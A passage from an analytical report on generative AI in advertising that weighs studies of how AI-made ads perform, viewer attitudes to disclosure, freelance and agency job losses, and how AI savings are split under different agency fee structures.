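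Fiat's brief called for a rebellious tone and subtle humour, and the generated version was among the least moving ads in the set. Ipsos also found that only three of the ten generated ads told a story, compared with 49 per cent of ads in its other research. A share that low would occur about one time in five even if Gemini's ads generally told stories as often as ads made by people.

### Famous campaigns and Kantar's database

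Livadic's October 2024 study tested ten campaigns that all used AI. It gave each ad one point for every stage in which AI had a distinct part: concept, script, audio, visuals and production. Ads with one or two points counted as human-led and the rest as AI-led. The slides for Ipsos' *Misfits and the Machine* list five in each group. Ipsos tested the ads on 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and Japan.

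The human-led ads scored 38 per cent higher than the AI-led ads on the short-term index and 39 per cent higher on the long-term one. The AI-led ads scored 6 per cent below Ipsos' short-term norm and 15 per cent below its long-term norm.

One ad accounts for much of the AI-led group's weakness. It was an unofficial Oreo commercial that an independent creator made using AI at every stage, and it scored 62 and 49 on the two indices. If each group's figure is a simple average, the other four AI-led ads averaged about 102 and 94. Without the Oreo ad, the AI-led group scores slightly better than a normal ad on the short-term index, and the human-led group's lead on that index shrinks from 38 to about 27 per cent.

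The groups also differed in more than their use of AI. The human-led group included Heinz's ketchup pictures and Coca-Cola's "Masterpiece", which large agencies made for well-known products. Livadic notes that the three human-led ads she describes in detail had won awards. The AI-led group included the Toys "R" Us film made with Sora and a BodyArmor commercial that deliberately used fake-looking pictures to contrast with a drink free of artificial ingredients. Good agencies may have chosen to use AI for only one or two stages. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI-assisted ads can do very well than it is that extra AI makes an ad worse.

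In *Rethinking AI-generated advertising*, Erdem and Šídlová analysed hundreds of ads in Kantar's database that had used generative AI, drawing on survey answers and facial coding, in which software reads viewers' expressions. The ads ranged from weak to strong, so a brand's use of AI does little to predict how its ad will score.

How noticeable the AI was mattered more. Of the ads in which ordinary viewers wouldn't notice it, more than 40 per cent reached the top tier for being memorable and linked to the brand, a modest advantage if a tier is a third of all ads. Ads with obvious AI did worse, and they were the main reason that generative AI ads had weaker branding on average. Generated images on Taboola also did well if they passed for human work. Both results have the same weakness, which is that a team with little skill or money is more likely to leave faults that viewers notice, and its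 ad might have been poor without AI too.

In facial coding tests, viewers reacted more strongly to ads made with AI, but less positively overall. Erdem and Šídlová warn that even smiles can mislead, since viewers of an early generated pizza commercial were smiling partly at the strange way people ate. In an unofficial Veo 3 ad for the canned water Liquid Death, the pictures were convincing and the jokes got a strong reaction, but the brand was missing from the funniest moments, a mistake a human writer could also have made. The ad scored in the bottom quarter of all Kantar's tests for brand memorability.

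The research firm NIQ showed generated ads of varying quality to more than 2,000 people and measured the brain activity of 150 of them, according to Trade Magazin's *AI-Generated Ads May Have A Negative Effect On Consumer Perceptions*. NIQ found that poor visuals distracted viewers from the message.

### Coca-Cola's top marks

System1 has tested three versions of Coca-Cola's "Holidays Are Coming", and all three received its highest rating.

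| Version | Audience | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional film, last aired in 2020 and tested in 2023 | General public | 5.9 |
| Generated film, 2024 | General public | 5.9 |
| Generated film, 2025 | General public | 5.9 |
| Generated film, 2025 | Gen Z men | 2.2 |
| Generated film, 2025 | Gen Z women | 2.5 |

The first row comes from LBB (2023), the second from System1's *Holiday Highlights* and the last two from System1's *4 Festive Themes from 2025* (2025). The scores show that generators didn't ruin the film for most viewers, but not whether it got slightly better or worse, because the conventional version already had the maximum score. The same problem affects System1's *Re-Airs Reign Supreme in the 2025 Holiday Ad Rankings*, where at least six American Christmas ads tied on 5.9 and a Hershey's commercial from 1989 came first.

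System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* (2025) attributes the Coca-Cola commercial's score to the trucks, music and snow that the company has used for decades. A new brand couldn't count on the same goodwill for a generated commercial.

The reaction online was far more hostile. MediaPost described largely negative YouTube comments on the 2024 film and reported that Coca-Cola had hidden them. A small share of critics could explain the difference between the panel results and the online reaction. System1's panel for the 2025 film included a few people who criticised the AI. System1 collected more than 30,000 responses to over 200 Christmas ads that year, or roughly 150 per ad. If three people in 150 objected, that would be 2 per cent of viewers, or a million people in an audience of 50 million. That is more than enough to fill a comment section, but three objections would barely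 change the panel's average. Online critics had also usually heard that the film was generated, while many panel members apparently hadn't noticed.

The low scores from Gen Z are the most worrying result for Coca-Cola. The most prominent complaint was that AI had made the film, and some viewers wanted brands to pay "actual artists". But System1 published no Gen Z scores for the conventional version, and young men may not care much for sentimental Christmas films. Testing both versions on young viewers would show how much the use of AI contributed to the low scores.

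### What viewers say about disclosure

In the Ipsos and Syracuse study, 79 per cent of people said companies that use AI should have to disclose it. Yet Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports from an interview with Peruta that most viewers who were told an ad was AI-generated said this didn't affect their opinion of the brand or trust in it. This seems to conflict with Ipsos' statement that it never definitively told viewers how their ad was made. Perhaps the question was hypothetical or came at the end.

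The two answers are compatible, because people can want to know how an ad was made without intending to act on the information. Even if most people wouldn't think less of the brand, a sizeable minority might.

Opinion depends heavily on what the AI does. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, based on a 2026 survey with Bentley University, found that 75 per cent of American adults accept AI for brainstorming and early drafts if the business discloses it, and 53 per cent accept it for the final text, images or video. But 62 per cent consider generated people or voices unacceptable even with disclosure.

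Overall, 49 per cent of respondents viewed the use of AI to create ads negatively and 19 per cent positively. Adults under 30 were the most critical, with 66 per cent viewing it negatively, which fits System1's Gen Z scores. Republicans were less negative than Democrats, at 36 per cent compared with 59 per cent.

Gallup also found that 79 per cent of respondents said they had seen an ad in the past month that looked AI-made. This is compatible with the panel test, where viewers were poor at detecting AI-made ads. Someone who sees hundreds of ads a month has to suspect only one of them to be counted in Gallup's figure, and may be wrong about it.

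In the live test on Google's network, labelled ads got about a third fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones, so what people say about disclosure is a poor predictor of what they do. *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes experiments by Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee at the University of Mississippi, in which telling viewers that AI had made an emotional video ad could make it seem eerier and less effective. The reaction was weaker when viewers could see why AI belonged in the campaign. Choi told Ole Miss (2026) that AI is a good match when it is part of the creative idea, such as a personal experience for each customer that would otherwise be impossible, and not just a cheaper way to produce the ad. Heinz's ketchup campaign, which made the generator its subject, fits that description.

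## Jobs, freelance work and earnings

The best evidence on whether image generators have taken work from people comes from online freelance markets, where researchers can compare designers with workers whose jobs the generators barely affected. Official statistics cover far more people, but they record only how many jobs disappeared, not the reason. Surveys collect workers' own explanations, which may be wrong.

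### Freelance jobs before and after the first generators

If clients post fewer design jobs in the year after Midjourney opens, the cause could be Midjourney or a weak economy. Two research teams therefore subtracted the change in work that the new tools couldn't do:

effect of generators = change in image work − change in other work

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both kinds of work would have followed the same trend without the generators. Both teams checked that the two trends had matched before the generators arrived.

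In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) analysed about 1.2 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed freelance site. They compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, video services and audio services, and treated 20 July 2022 as the date image generators became public. After that date, posts for image work fell by 17 per cent relative to the other work (18 per cent for graphic design and 16 per cent for 3D modelling). The paper was later published in *Management Science* with the same 17 per cent estimate.

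The researchers counted the posts for each kind of work in each country and week, then took logarithms, so a change of −0.10 means a fall of about 10 per cent. These are their averages:

| Kind of work | Log of weekly posts, before | After | Change | Share of all posts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
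| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Image work fell by 0.34 on average and the other work by 0.15. The difference of 0.19 is the 17 per cent.

The last two columns suggest a much smaller effect. Image work rose from 27.6 to 30.2 per cent of all posts on the site, and the comparison work rose from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent. By this measure, image work lost only about 1 per cent relative to the comparison work.

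Part of the gap probably comes from weeks without any posts. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every count, which shrinks the measured changes in rare kinds of work. Suppose design posts in one country fall from 100 a week to 80, while audio posts fall from one every week to one in four weeks out of five. Both have fallen by a fifth, but the logarithm falls by 0.22 for design and 0.14 for audio. Some of the 17 per cent may come from this distortion. When Demirci and colleagues used a statistical model for counts, which avoids it, the fall was about 12 per cent. Two other methods gave 10 and 16 per cent. The estimates also give a country with few posts as much weight as the United States, so the loss may have been larger in small markets.

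The comparison also covers only five kinds of work. Video services gained share quickly, perhaps because short clips became popular on social media, and that growth would make design look worse by comparison even if generators had no effect. A fall of about a tenth in the typical country is a reasonable estimate, but quite uncertain.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After April 2022, when OpenAI first released DALL-E 2, people who offered design, image editing and art got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less exposed occupations, and earned 5.2 per cent less. Freelancers in the sample made around $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10 a month.

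The 2.1 per cent estimate is probably too small. Most freelancers get no new job in most months, and Hui and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a function that can handle zeros but doesn't give true percentages when there are so many. For writers after ChatGPT, they reported a 2 per cent fall in jobs. Yet a writer's chance of getting any job in a month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work got 4.7 per cent fewer jobs, which together make a fall of around 14 per cent. If the same is true of designers, Hui and colleagues' result is much closer to that of Demirci and colleagues than it appears.

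Two other features of the design also push the estimate down. Hui and colleagues saw only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023, so anyone who had already left is missing. They also started the "after" period in April 2022, months before the public could use DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, which left only a few months of data for the "before" period. They partly made up for this by comparing the same freelancers with themselves a year earlier, which gave similar and often larger losses.

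Freelancers who had earned more on Upwork before the generators arrived lost at least as much as others, and possibly more. Hui and colleagues offer several explanations, including that successful freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared.

*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, notes that Jing Liu and colleagues, who also used Upwork data, found no such loss in image work in 2023. All these estimates come from the first year or so of image generators, when their output was much worse than it is today.

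### Stock pictures

Advertisers who don't want to pay for a shoot have long bought ready-made photographs from stock-image sites. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest of these sites, again unnamed. Customers pay a subscription, every picture costs the same, and the photographer or illustrator receives 33 per cent of the net price.

In December 2022 the site began accepting AI-generated pictures if the artists labelled them, but for legal reasons it excluded generated pictures of real brands. The researchers could therefore compare search terms open to AI, such as "tennis ball", with terms that remained closed to it, such as "Starbucks". This gave them a better comparison group than most. They collected 3.3 million pictures under 1,841 search terms.

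| Per month, in the markets open to AI | Change |
|---|---|
| Artists adding pictures | 88% more (about 940) |
| Artists working without AI | 23% fewer (about 230) |
| New pictures | 78% more (about 4,900) |
| New pictures made without AI | About 800 fewer |
| Sales | 39% more |

Customers gained because they found more that they wanted to buy, but artists shared the extra sales with many newcomers. If all the percentages are measured from the same starting point, sales per artist fell by about 26 per cent and sales per new picture by about 22 per cent. Total sales of pictures made without AI also fell, so customers were replacing photographs and drawings with generated pictures as well as buying more.

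Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones, because the quality of the remaining human-made pictures rose. On Upwork, by contrast, strong freelancers suffered at least as much as weak ones. The stock site's fixed price may explain the difference. A good photographer's picture there costs the customer no more than a generated one, whereas a good freelancer on Upwork costs much more.

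Non-AI artists fared better in pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which may be hard to supply for a generated face. Niche subjects, which have smaller markets, moved almost entirely to AI.

The branded pictures are an imperfect comparison group. Before the change, 82 per cent of new branded pictures eventually sold, compared with 24 per cent of the others. Goldberg and Lam could also see only whether a picture had ever sold, not how many times, so their figures don't measure how much income photographers lost.

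The volume of AI-generated images also caused problems for photographers. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), new submissions to Adobe's stock site sometimes waited more than two months for approval instead of the usual few days. Many photographers reported mass rejections, and in May 2025 Adobe limited how much each contributor could upload. The limits depended partly on past sales and acceptance rates, which favours established contributors over beginners.

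*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that after an image generator arrived, illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for manga-style art, posted less if they didn't adopt AI, and illustrations got fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same characters in the same style from panel to panel, which image generators struggle to produce. Advertisers have had the same difficulty. Svedka's work on one robot character, for example, took four months.

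### Employment in advertising, design and film

Official figures for whole industries look worse than the freelance studies, but AI is a less convincing explanation for them. American advertising and public relations firms employed 476,000 people in August 2026, 1.4 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026). MediaPost put the peak at 502,900 in 2023, which would make the total fall about 5 per cent, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable because the government revises them.

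Broader counts show steeper losses. The journalist Joseph Politano calculated from government job counts that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Wilkins (2026) reported his analysis under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, but the job counts don't record causes. The losses began around the time ChatGPT appeared, although a great deal else happened in those years.

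Causes other than AI account for much of the job loss in film. According to Axios (2026), about a third of the 370,000 jobs lost in the American information sector since 2022, or some 120,000, were in film and sound recording. It attributes these losses to the end of the streaming boom, mergers and the move of production abroad. Hollywood writers also went on strike for 148 days in 2023.

Otis College argues in *Creative Disruption* (2026) that AI was not the reason for California's loss of about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025. It also points to advertisers' shift in spending from television and print to social media, where it says ads are less polished and depend less on studios.

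Comparing the sectors supports the college's view:

| Sector | Period | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| California film, television and sound | Late 2022 to 2025 | −29.6% |
| California creative economy as a whole | Late 2022 to 2025 | −14% |
| California specialised design firms | 2022 to 2025 | −4.8% |
| UK creative industries | 2023 to 2024 | −0.4% |

Film lost about six times as large a share of its jobs as design, which suggests that generators did not cause most of the losses. If they had, design firms should have lost jobs first and most, because image generators have been useful since 2022, while video generators with sound arrived only in 2025. The design sector had more jobs in 2025 (25,600) than in 2021 (24,300), according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). Its loss of 1,000 jobs in 2025 was the largest in those years and could be the start of an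 effect from better tools, but one year is limited evidence.

These counts cover employees but omit freelancers, which is a serious gap. A design firm that generates its illustrations will stop hiring freelance illustrators long before it dismisses a designer, without changing any payroll figure. British figures cover both groups. Bristol Creative Industries' *Creative industries sees drop in employee jobs and rise in self-employed roles* (2025) reports that the number of employees fell by 31,000 in 2024, while the number of self-employed people rose by 21,000. Some of the newly self-employed may be former employees looking for work, so the rise doesn't show that there was more work. The British definition of the creative industries also includes software, so these figures are an imprecise measure of changes in advertising.

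### British agencies and their youngest staff

The IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies, counts its members' staff every September. In 2025 they employed 24,963 people, 6.8 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to IPA (2026). Staff numbers fell by 14.3 per cent at creative and other non-media agencies and rose by 2.4 per cent at media agencies.

The number of employees aged 25 or under fell by 19.2 per cent, from 3,632 to 2,936. They had been 14 per cent of the workforce but made up 38 per cent of the overall decline. The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out* adds that their share of the workforce has fallen from 17.4 to 11.8 per cent in three years.

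Agencies shrank mostly by not replacing people who left. Among departures for which the IPA had details, 58.5 per cent were resignations and 14.3 per cent were redundancies. Vacancies fell by 41 per cent, and the share of agencies with graduate trainees or apprentices dropped from 56 to 43 per cent. Whatever its cause, a hiring freeze hurts young people looking for work and tends to raise the average age of staff.

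The IPA also asked agencies about AI, and 8 per cent said they had cut staff in the past year as a direct result of it. If those agencies were of average size, they would have had to cut 85 per cent of their staff to produce the whole 6.8 per cent fall. If they were larger and employed 40 per cent of the industry, a 17 per cent cut would have been enough, but only if nothing else contributed to the fall. AI therefore probably accounts for a minority of the decline. The survey may miss agencies that hired fewer juniors because a generator now does the resizing, since executives may not think of that as cutting staff.

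The Media Leader also raises the possibility of "AI-washing", in which executives exaggerate AI's role in redundancies because new technology sounds better to investors than falling income. The agencies had reason to cut costs apart from AI, as share prices in the sector had been falling for months. The journal counts only three earlier periods since the 1980s when employment fell this much, all following recessions or the pandemic.

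More agencies expect to cut staff than have done so. Twenty-four per cent expected to reduce staff because of AI in the following 12 months, with 30 per cent among creative agencies and 10 per cent among media agencies. The difference between creative and media agencies fits the kind of work generators do, though people have often done less with AI than they predicted, as the IAB's buyers did.

### Mergers and lost clients

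The biggest announced cuts come from two holding companies, and each has an obvious cause besides AI. WPP cut 7,000 jobs between June 2024 and June 2025 as its growth weakened, according to The Media Leader. Omnicom announced 4,000 cuts after completing its purchase of a rival, Interpublic, in December 2025. It folded the agencies DDB and MullenLowe into TBWA, and FCB into BBDO. Companies that merge usually cut duplicate jobs, such as those in finance, whatever technology they use.

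Omnicom's cuts also came too late to affect the IPA's September 2025 count. The merger itself could still have affected it, because managers who expect a merger tend to leave posts empty.

According to Brinsa's *Fact Brief* (2026), the five largest advertising holding companies use AI in the same parts of their business, but their 2026 results diverge. This is rough evidence that AI is not the main influence on their results. Winning or losing a few huge clients probably matters more in any one year, and agencies' fees also matter.

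Few companies want beginners, and mergers can't explain why. In May 2026, entry-level roles made up 1 per cent of vacancies in Australia's digital advertising industry, according to AdNews' *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring* (2026), and half of all advertised positions required at least six years' experience. The 1 per cent figure comes from 54 organisations with a vacancy rate of 2.4 per cent, so it may represent only a few jobs. In response, Publicis said it had tripled its hiring of coordinators, a junior role, in a year.

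In the United States, a report by the 4As and DBC suggests that agencies have ended the apprenticeship through which they trained future leaders, according to MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* (2026). By September, Digiday's *‘Not hiring’ entry-level talent* (2026) reported that executives acknowledged a crisis and connected it with AI. The loss of entry-level jobs is the most plausible effect of AI on agency staff so far, because juniors have traditionally done the versioning, rough layouts and picture research that agencies now give to software. If agencies are underestimating how many juniors they need, they will be short of experienced people in several years.

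### What creative workers report

Surveys can reach freelancers who are missing from payroll figures. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, reports that in a Society of Authors survey, 26 per cent of British illustrators said they had lost work because of AI by early 2024 and 37 per cent said their income had fallen. The second figure may be higher because some clients kept commissioning illustrators but paid them less.

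Illustrators who have lost work have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about AI. If they were three times as likely to answer as other illustrators, the true share would be about 10 per cent, not 26. The survey could also undercount losses, because illustrators who have left the profession may no longer belong to the society. Illustrators are unusually exposed because their finished product is a single digital image, which is what the first generators made.

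A survey by Creative UK, an industry body, better separates the effect of AI from other causes of lost work. Critical Playground reports that 66 per cent of creative freelancers had seen a drop in work since 2020, while just over a fifth said that generative AI had reduced demand for their services. Even if everyone who blamed AI was among those with less work, more than 40 per cent of freelancers had lost work without blaming AI. Freelancers can't always know the cause, though, because clients who start generating images don't usually tell the illustrator.

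The people who use these tools are often also hurt by them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI, seven said it was replacing human work, and six were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. A freelancer who works faster can take more jobs, but clients can pay less once all freelancers work faster. The interviews are too few to measure how common this is, but they help explain why freelancers adopt a tool that they expect to hurt them.

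Models and voice actors hardly appear in these figures. An advertiser that uses a synthetic performer saves the session fee and any later payments, so performers clearly could lose income, but the actual loss is hard to count. Nearly half of the fakes that Resemble AI labelled in Meta's ads showed a person, but many of those ads would otherwise have used a cheap stock photograph, or nobody at all. CEPIC cites a survey in which 54.6 per cent of visual artists were afraid of losing income to AI, but this figure does not measure how many actually lost income.

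### New work with generators

Some companies now pay people specifically to work with generators, usually in small teams such as the five specialists on Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas film. Official job statistics have no category for AI artists or generative producers, so there is no reliable total. Agencies often change the requirements for existing jobs instead of creating new ones. Javier Santana of the agency Chemistry said in Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’* that fluency with AI had become an expectation.

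Freelance job posts give a better idea of what clients want. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) classified Upwork posts as AI-related if they asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve what an AI had made. Between 2023 and 2025, video production and social media campaign management became a larger part of AI-related work. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher in AI-related posts than in other posts of the same category and month.

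The 52 per cent figure averages all kinds of work on Upwork, where the largest group of AI-related tasks is building chatbots and machine-learning models. A freelance illustrator shouldn't expect the same increase from learning Midjourney. The posts also include slightly more tasks, and their budgets are what clients offer, not what freelancers earn. Earlier research by Upwork found that simple AI jobs were becoming more common but paying less, while demand grew for complex services that include checking and correcting AI output.

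Chin and colleagues also give the most recent picture of demand for visual work. Some of the changes in share between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 were large:

| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Early 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 8.6% | 10.0% | +16% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.6% | 10.5% | −1% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.8% | 5.2% | −12% |
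| Art and illustration | 1.2% | 1.1% | −11% |

These figures are shares of a market that seems to have been shrinking. Chin and colleagues report that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of all Upwork posts over two years, which implies that the total also fell. Video posts grew by about a third relative to the rest between early 2023 and late 2025. If the total number of posts fell by a quarter in that time, the number of video posts would have stayed about the same.

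The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if clients and freelancers see AI as a source of work. They do report the losses, and they don't claim to show cause and effect.

### Whether more ads can make up for less work on each

Cheaper production can destroy jobs or create them, depending on how much more of it people buy:

hours of work = number of assets × hours per asset

If generators cut the hours per asset by 60 per cent, advertisers must order 2.5 times as many assets to keep the same number of people busy. The production team that Google featured did exactly this. If each employee made 50 per cent more ads, as in Ju and Aral's experiment, an agency would need 50 per cent more orders.

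Some evidence supports the optimistic reading. Unilever may now spend about a fifth more on content than in 2024, even though each asset costs far less. Sales on the stock-image site rose by 39 per cent. Small advertisers that never paid for a film can now have one without taking work from anybody. Clients still hire people to make video, even though they could generate clips themselves.

The evidence of displacement is stronger for people who made single pictures for a living. Job posts for image work fell on the freelance site relative to other work, illustration is still losing share on Upwork, and the stock site lost nearly a quarter of its artists who worked without AI while its sales grew. The stock site shows that displacement can occur in a growing market. The extra money went largely to newcomers who used generators, and some of the earlier suppliers were worse off.

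Higher spending may not reach creative workers. Unilever's extra money could go to software, computing and social media creators. The British agency figures may reflect a similar shift, with fewer people in creative agencies and more in media agencies, though AI is only one possible reason.

Video is the most uncertain case. Chin and colleagues found that art and illustration made up 5.9 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but only 1.1 per cent of Upwork posts, so people evidently make many such pictures themselves. Video and animation made up 1.0 per cent of conversations and 10.0 per cent of posts. Clients may be hiring video editors because a finished film needs skills that generators lack, or because the generators weren't yet good and convenient enough. If the second explanation is right, video editors could lose work as illustrators have, but a few years later.

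## Fees, contracts and clients' objections

Agencies mostly sell their employees' time, so a tool that cuts the hours on a job can also cut the agency's income. How much of the saving reaches the client depends on how the contract sets the price.

### An example of who keeps the saving

Under hourly billing, an agency charges for the hours worked at a rate that covers salaries, overheads and profit. A monthly retainer usually works much the same way. A fixed price works like a production company's firm bid. Under output-based pricing, the client pays a set amount for each asset.

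Suppose an agency bills a 500-hour job at $200 an hour and its staff cost $140 an hour, so it keeps $30,000. It then buys AI tools that cost $5,000 for this job and cut the work to 300 hours.

| | Before AI | With AI, hourly billing | With AI, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff cost | $70,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Tools | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
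| Agency keeps | $30,000 | $13,000 | $53,000 |
| Agency keeps if the freed staff have nothing else to do | – | −$15,000 | $25,000 |

The tools save $23,000 in total. Under hourly billing, the client's bill falls by $40,000 and the agency is $17,000 worse off, because it loses its $60 margin on each of 200 hours and pays for the tools. Under a fixed price, the agency keeps the $23,000, at least until the client learns how long the job took. Any price between $77,000 and $100,000 would leave both sides better off than before. To keep its $30,000 margin under hourly billing, the agency would have to raise its rate to about $257, which is hard to defend to a procurement department that compares rates.

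Output-based pricing initially works like a fixed price. If the job is 200 banners at $500 each, the agency keeps $53,000 of the $100,000 fee. But banners are easy to compare, and a rival with the same tools can offer them at $385 each and still make $30,000.

The last row of the table matters because agencies pay salaries whether or not their staff are busy. If the agency has no other work for the 200 freed hours, it loses money under hourly billing and makes less than before even at the fixed price. It gains only if it sells those hours or employs fewer people. If the client spent the $40,000 it saved on another 200 hours from the same agency, the agency would keep $25,000, and the client would get more work for its original budget.

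### What agencies tell investors about prices

Most American agencies seem to pay for the tools themselves. According to Forrester, 61 per cent classify AI as a "cost of business" and 31 per cent plan to earn money from AI agents within 24 months. The 61 per cent may still recover the expense through their rates, as agencies do with rent, but the survey doesn't measure whether those rates have risen.

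In July 2025, Omnicom's chief executive, John Wren, expected agencies' pay to shift increasingly to "outcomes", though only a handful of clients were trying this, according to Digiday's *AI is reshaping Omnicom’s workflow. Its revenue model may be next*. He had also suggested that clients would spend their savings from AI with Omnicom. By February 2026 he expected this of only some clients, Cross-Kovoor (2026) reported in *Omnicom Prepares Further Cuts as it Streamlines its Business Post-Merger*. With other clients, Omnicom would negotiate performance goals and expect a share when its ideas made a lot of money.

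On Omnicom's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in July, an analyst asked whether clients were putting the savings back into advertising or spending them elsewhere. Wren replied that Omnicom was sharing savings with clients where there were any, but he gave no figures and didn't say where the money went. He added that the market had not yet seen what AI costs, which suggests that the tool costs in the table could rise.

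WPP's chief executive, Cindy Rose, said more directly in August that she expected AI to have a "short-term deflationary impact on pricing", because clients would want agencies to pass on their productivity gains (WPP, 2026). She said that putting a number on the effect would be hazardous. Like Wren, she hoped that clients would reinvest the savings, and she considered AI a growth opportunity overall.

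Outcome-based pay would end disputes over hours but start disputes over how to measure results. Suppose the agency in the example charges its costs of $47,000 plus 3 per cent of the extra sales its campaign brings. It would need $1 million of extra sales to make its usual $30,000. Estimates of extra sales are rough, and an error of 20 per cent would change the fee by $6,000. The client would also have to share sales data and accept that the agency may be paid for sales partly due to price cuts or good weather.

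### What the holding companies' results show

Income from creative work is falling at the two holding companies that publish a figure for it, as would be expected if AI were quickly lowering the price of that work. The percentages below are changes from a year earlier, excluding currency movements and acquisitions. WPP's figures also exclude pass-through costs, the money an agency collects from clients and pays to suppliers.

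| Company and period | Whole company | Media | Creative or advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPP, first half of 2026 | −4.7% | −5.4% | −4.9% |
| WPP, third quarter of 2026 | −2.1% | +0.3% | −5.1% |
| Omnicom, second quarter of 2026 | +6.1% | Just over +10% | Down high single digits |
| Publicis, third quarter of 2026 | +5% | Up high single digits | No figure |

The rows come from WPP's *2026 Interim Results* (2026), Koopman's *WPP sales return to growth as Cindy Rose’s turnaround gathers pace* (2026), Omnicom's call and MediaPost's *Publicis Grew 5% In Q3, Maintains Full-Year Outlook* (2026). Publicis's media business, which includes commerce and influencer marketing, made up 62 per cent of its net revenue. If that part grew by 8 per cent, the rest was roughly flat.

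Agency managers mostly attribute their companies' results to causes other than generators. *WPP unveils return-to-growth plan* (Bowman, 2026) reports that WPP's adjusted revenue fell 5.4 per cent in 2025. That year its then chief executive, Mark Read, blamed pressure on clients' spending and a slow market for new business. Digiday's *WPP’s ‘unacceptable’ results show scale of turnaround challenge facing new boss* reported that his successor, Rose, thought the company had been too slow to adapt to clients' needs. In 2026 WPP attributed the fall in media to clients lost the year before, and the fall in creative work to lower spending by clients. Omnicom's finance chief, Philip Angelastro, attributed the change in its advertising business largely to reorganisation after the merger with Interpublic.

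Executives have a reason not to tell shareholders that their product is getting cheaper, so their explanations need checking. One check comes from Julien Roch, an analyst at Barclays, who estimated on WPP's August call that the company's revenue would fall by about 4 per cent in 2026. Departed clients would subtract 6 percentage points and new ones would add about 3, so the clients who stayed must be spending about 1 per cent less. He put the equivalent fall in 2025 at about 4 per cent. WPP's finance chief, Joanne Wilson, said that clients had cut spending sharply after the American tariffs of April 2025 and that their budgets had since stabilised.

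That is evidence against a rapid collapse in prices, because continuing clients cut their spending less in 2026, when AI tools were better and more widely used. It can't rule out a modest effect, because the figure combines price and volume, and clients who left to make their ads in-house are counted with all other lost clients.

WPP's revenue per employee provides another rough test. In the example, a fixed price raises the agency's revenue per hour worked by two thirds, while hourly billing leaves it unchanged. WPP's revenue less pass-through costs was about £48,900 per employee in the first half of 2026, up 3 per cent from £47,400 a year earlier. Either AI has saved few hours across the company or WPP has passed most of the saving on to clients. Even that rise may not come from AI, since WPP was also cutting corporate staff and duplicate roles.

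Omnicom's results need more caution. Its 6.1 per cent figure excludes businesses it has sold or plans to sell, which Wren acknowledged had been holding back growth. Omnicom also counts its content automation business as media, which moves some production out of the creative figures, as MediaCat's *AI will bring Omnicom closer to publishers* points out. Part of the decline in advertising could therefore be work that Omnicom still does but reports as media.

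### Production in-house and at agencies

A client that doesn't like its agency's terms can buy a generator and make the ads itself, as Wyndham and Opella do. In-house teams were common before generators were available. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents American advertisers, found that 58 per cent of its members had an in-house agency in 2013, 78 per cent in 2018 and 82 per cent in 2023. Most of the growth came before 2022, so generators can't have caused it, although they may now be increasing how much work existing teams take on.

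WPP's production business would probably suffer first if large advertisers moved this work in-house, but it grew 1.6 per cent in the first half of 2026 and 2.5 per cent in the third quarter. WPP attributed the growth to new clients and strong demand in Asia and Latin America. The growth shows that some large clients still want an agency to do this work, but little else, because production is only 5 per cent of the company.

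British advertisers report more change in their relationships with production agencies than with creative or media agencies. ISBA's published results don't show how those relationships changed, and the cause could be lower prices, new tools or a move in-house. The results do show growing pressure on cost, because the share of respondents whose company's AI strategy aims mainly at efficiency rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026, according to Meier. An advertiser with that aim is unlikely to let its agency keep the whole $23,000.

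### Clients' restrictions on AI

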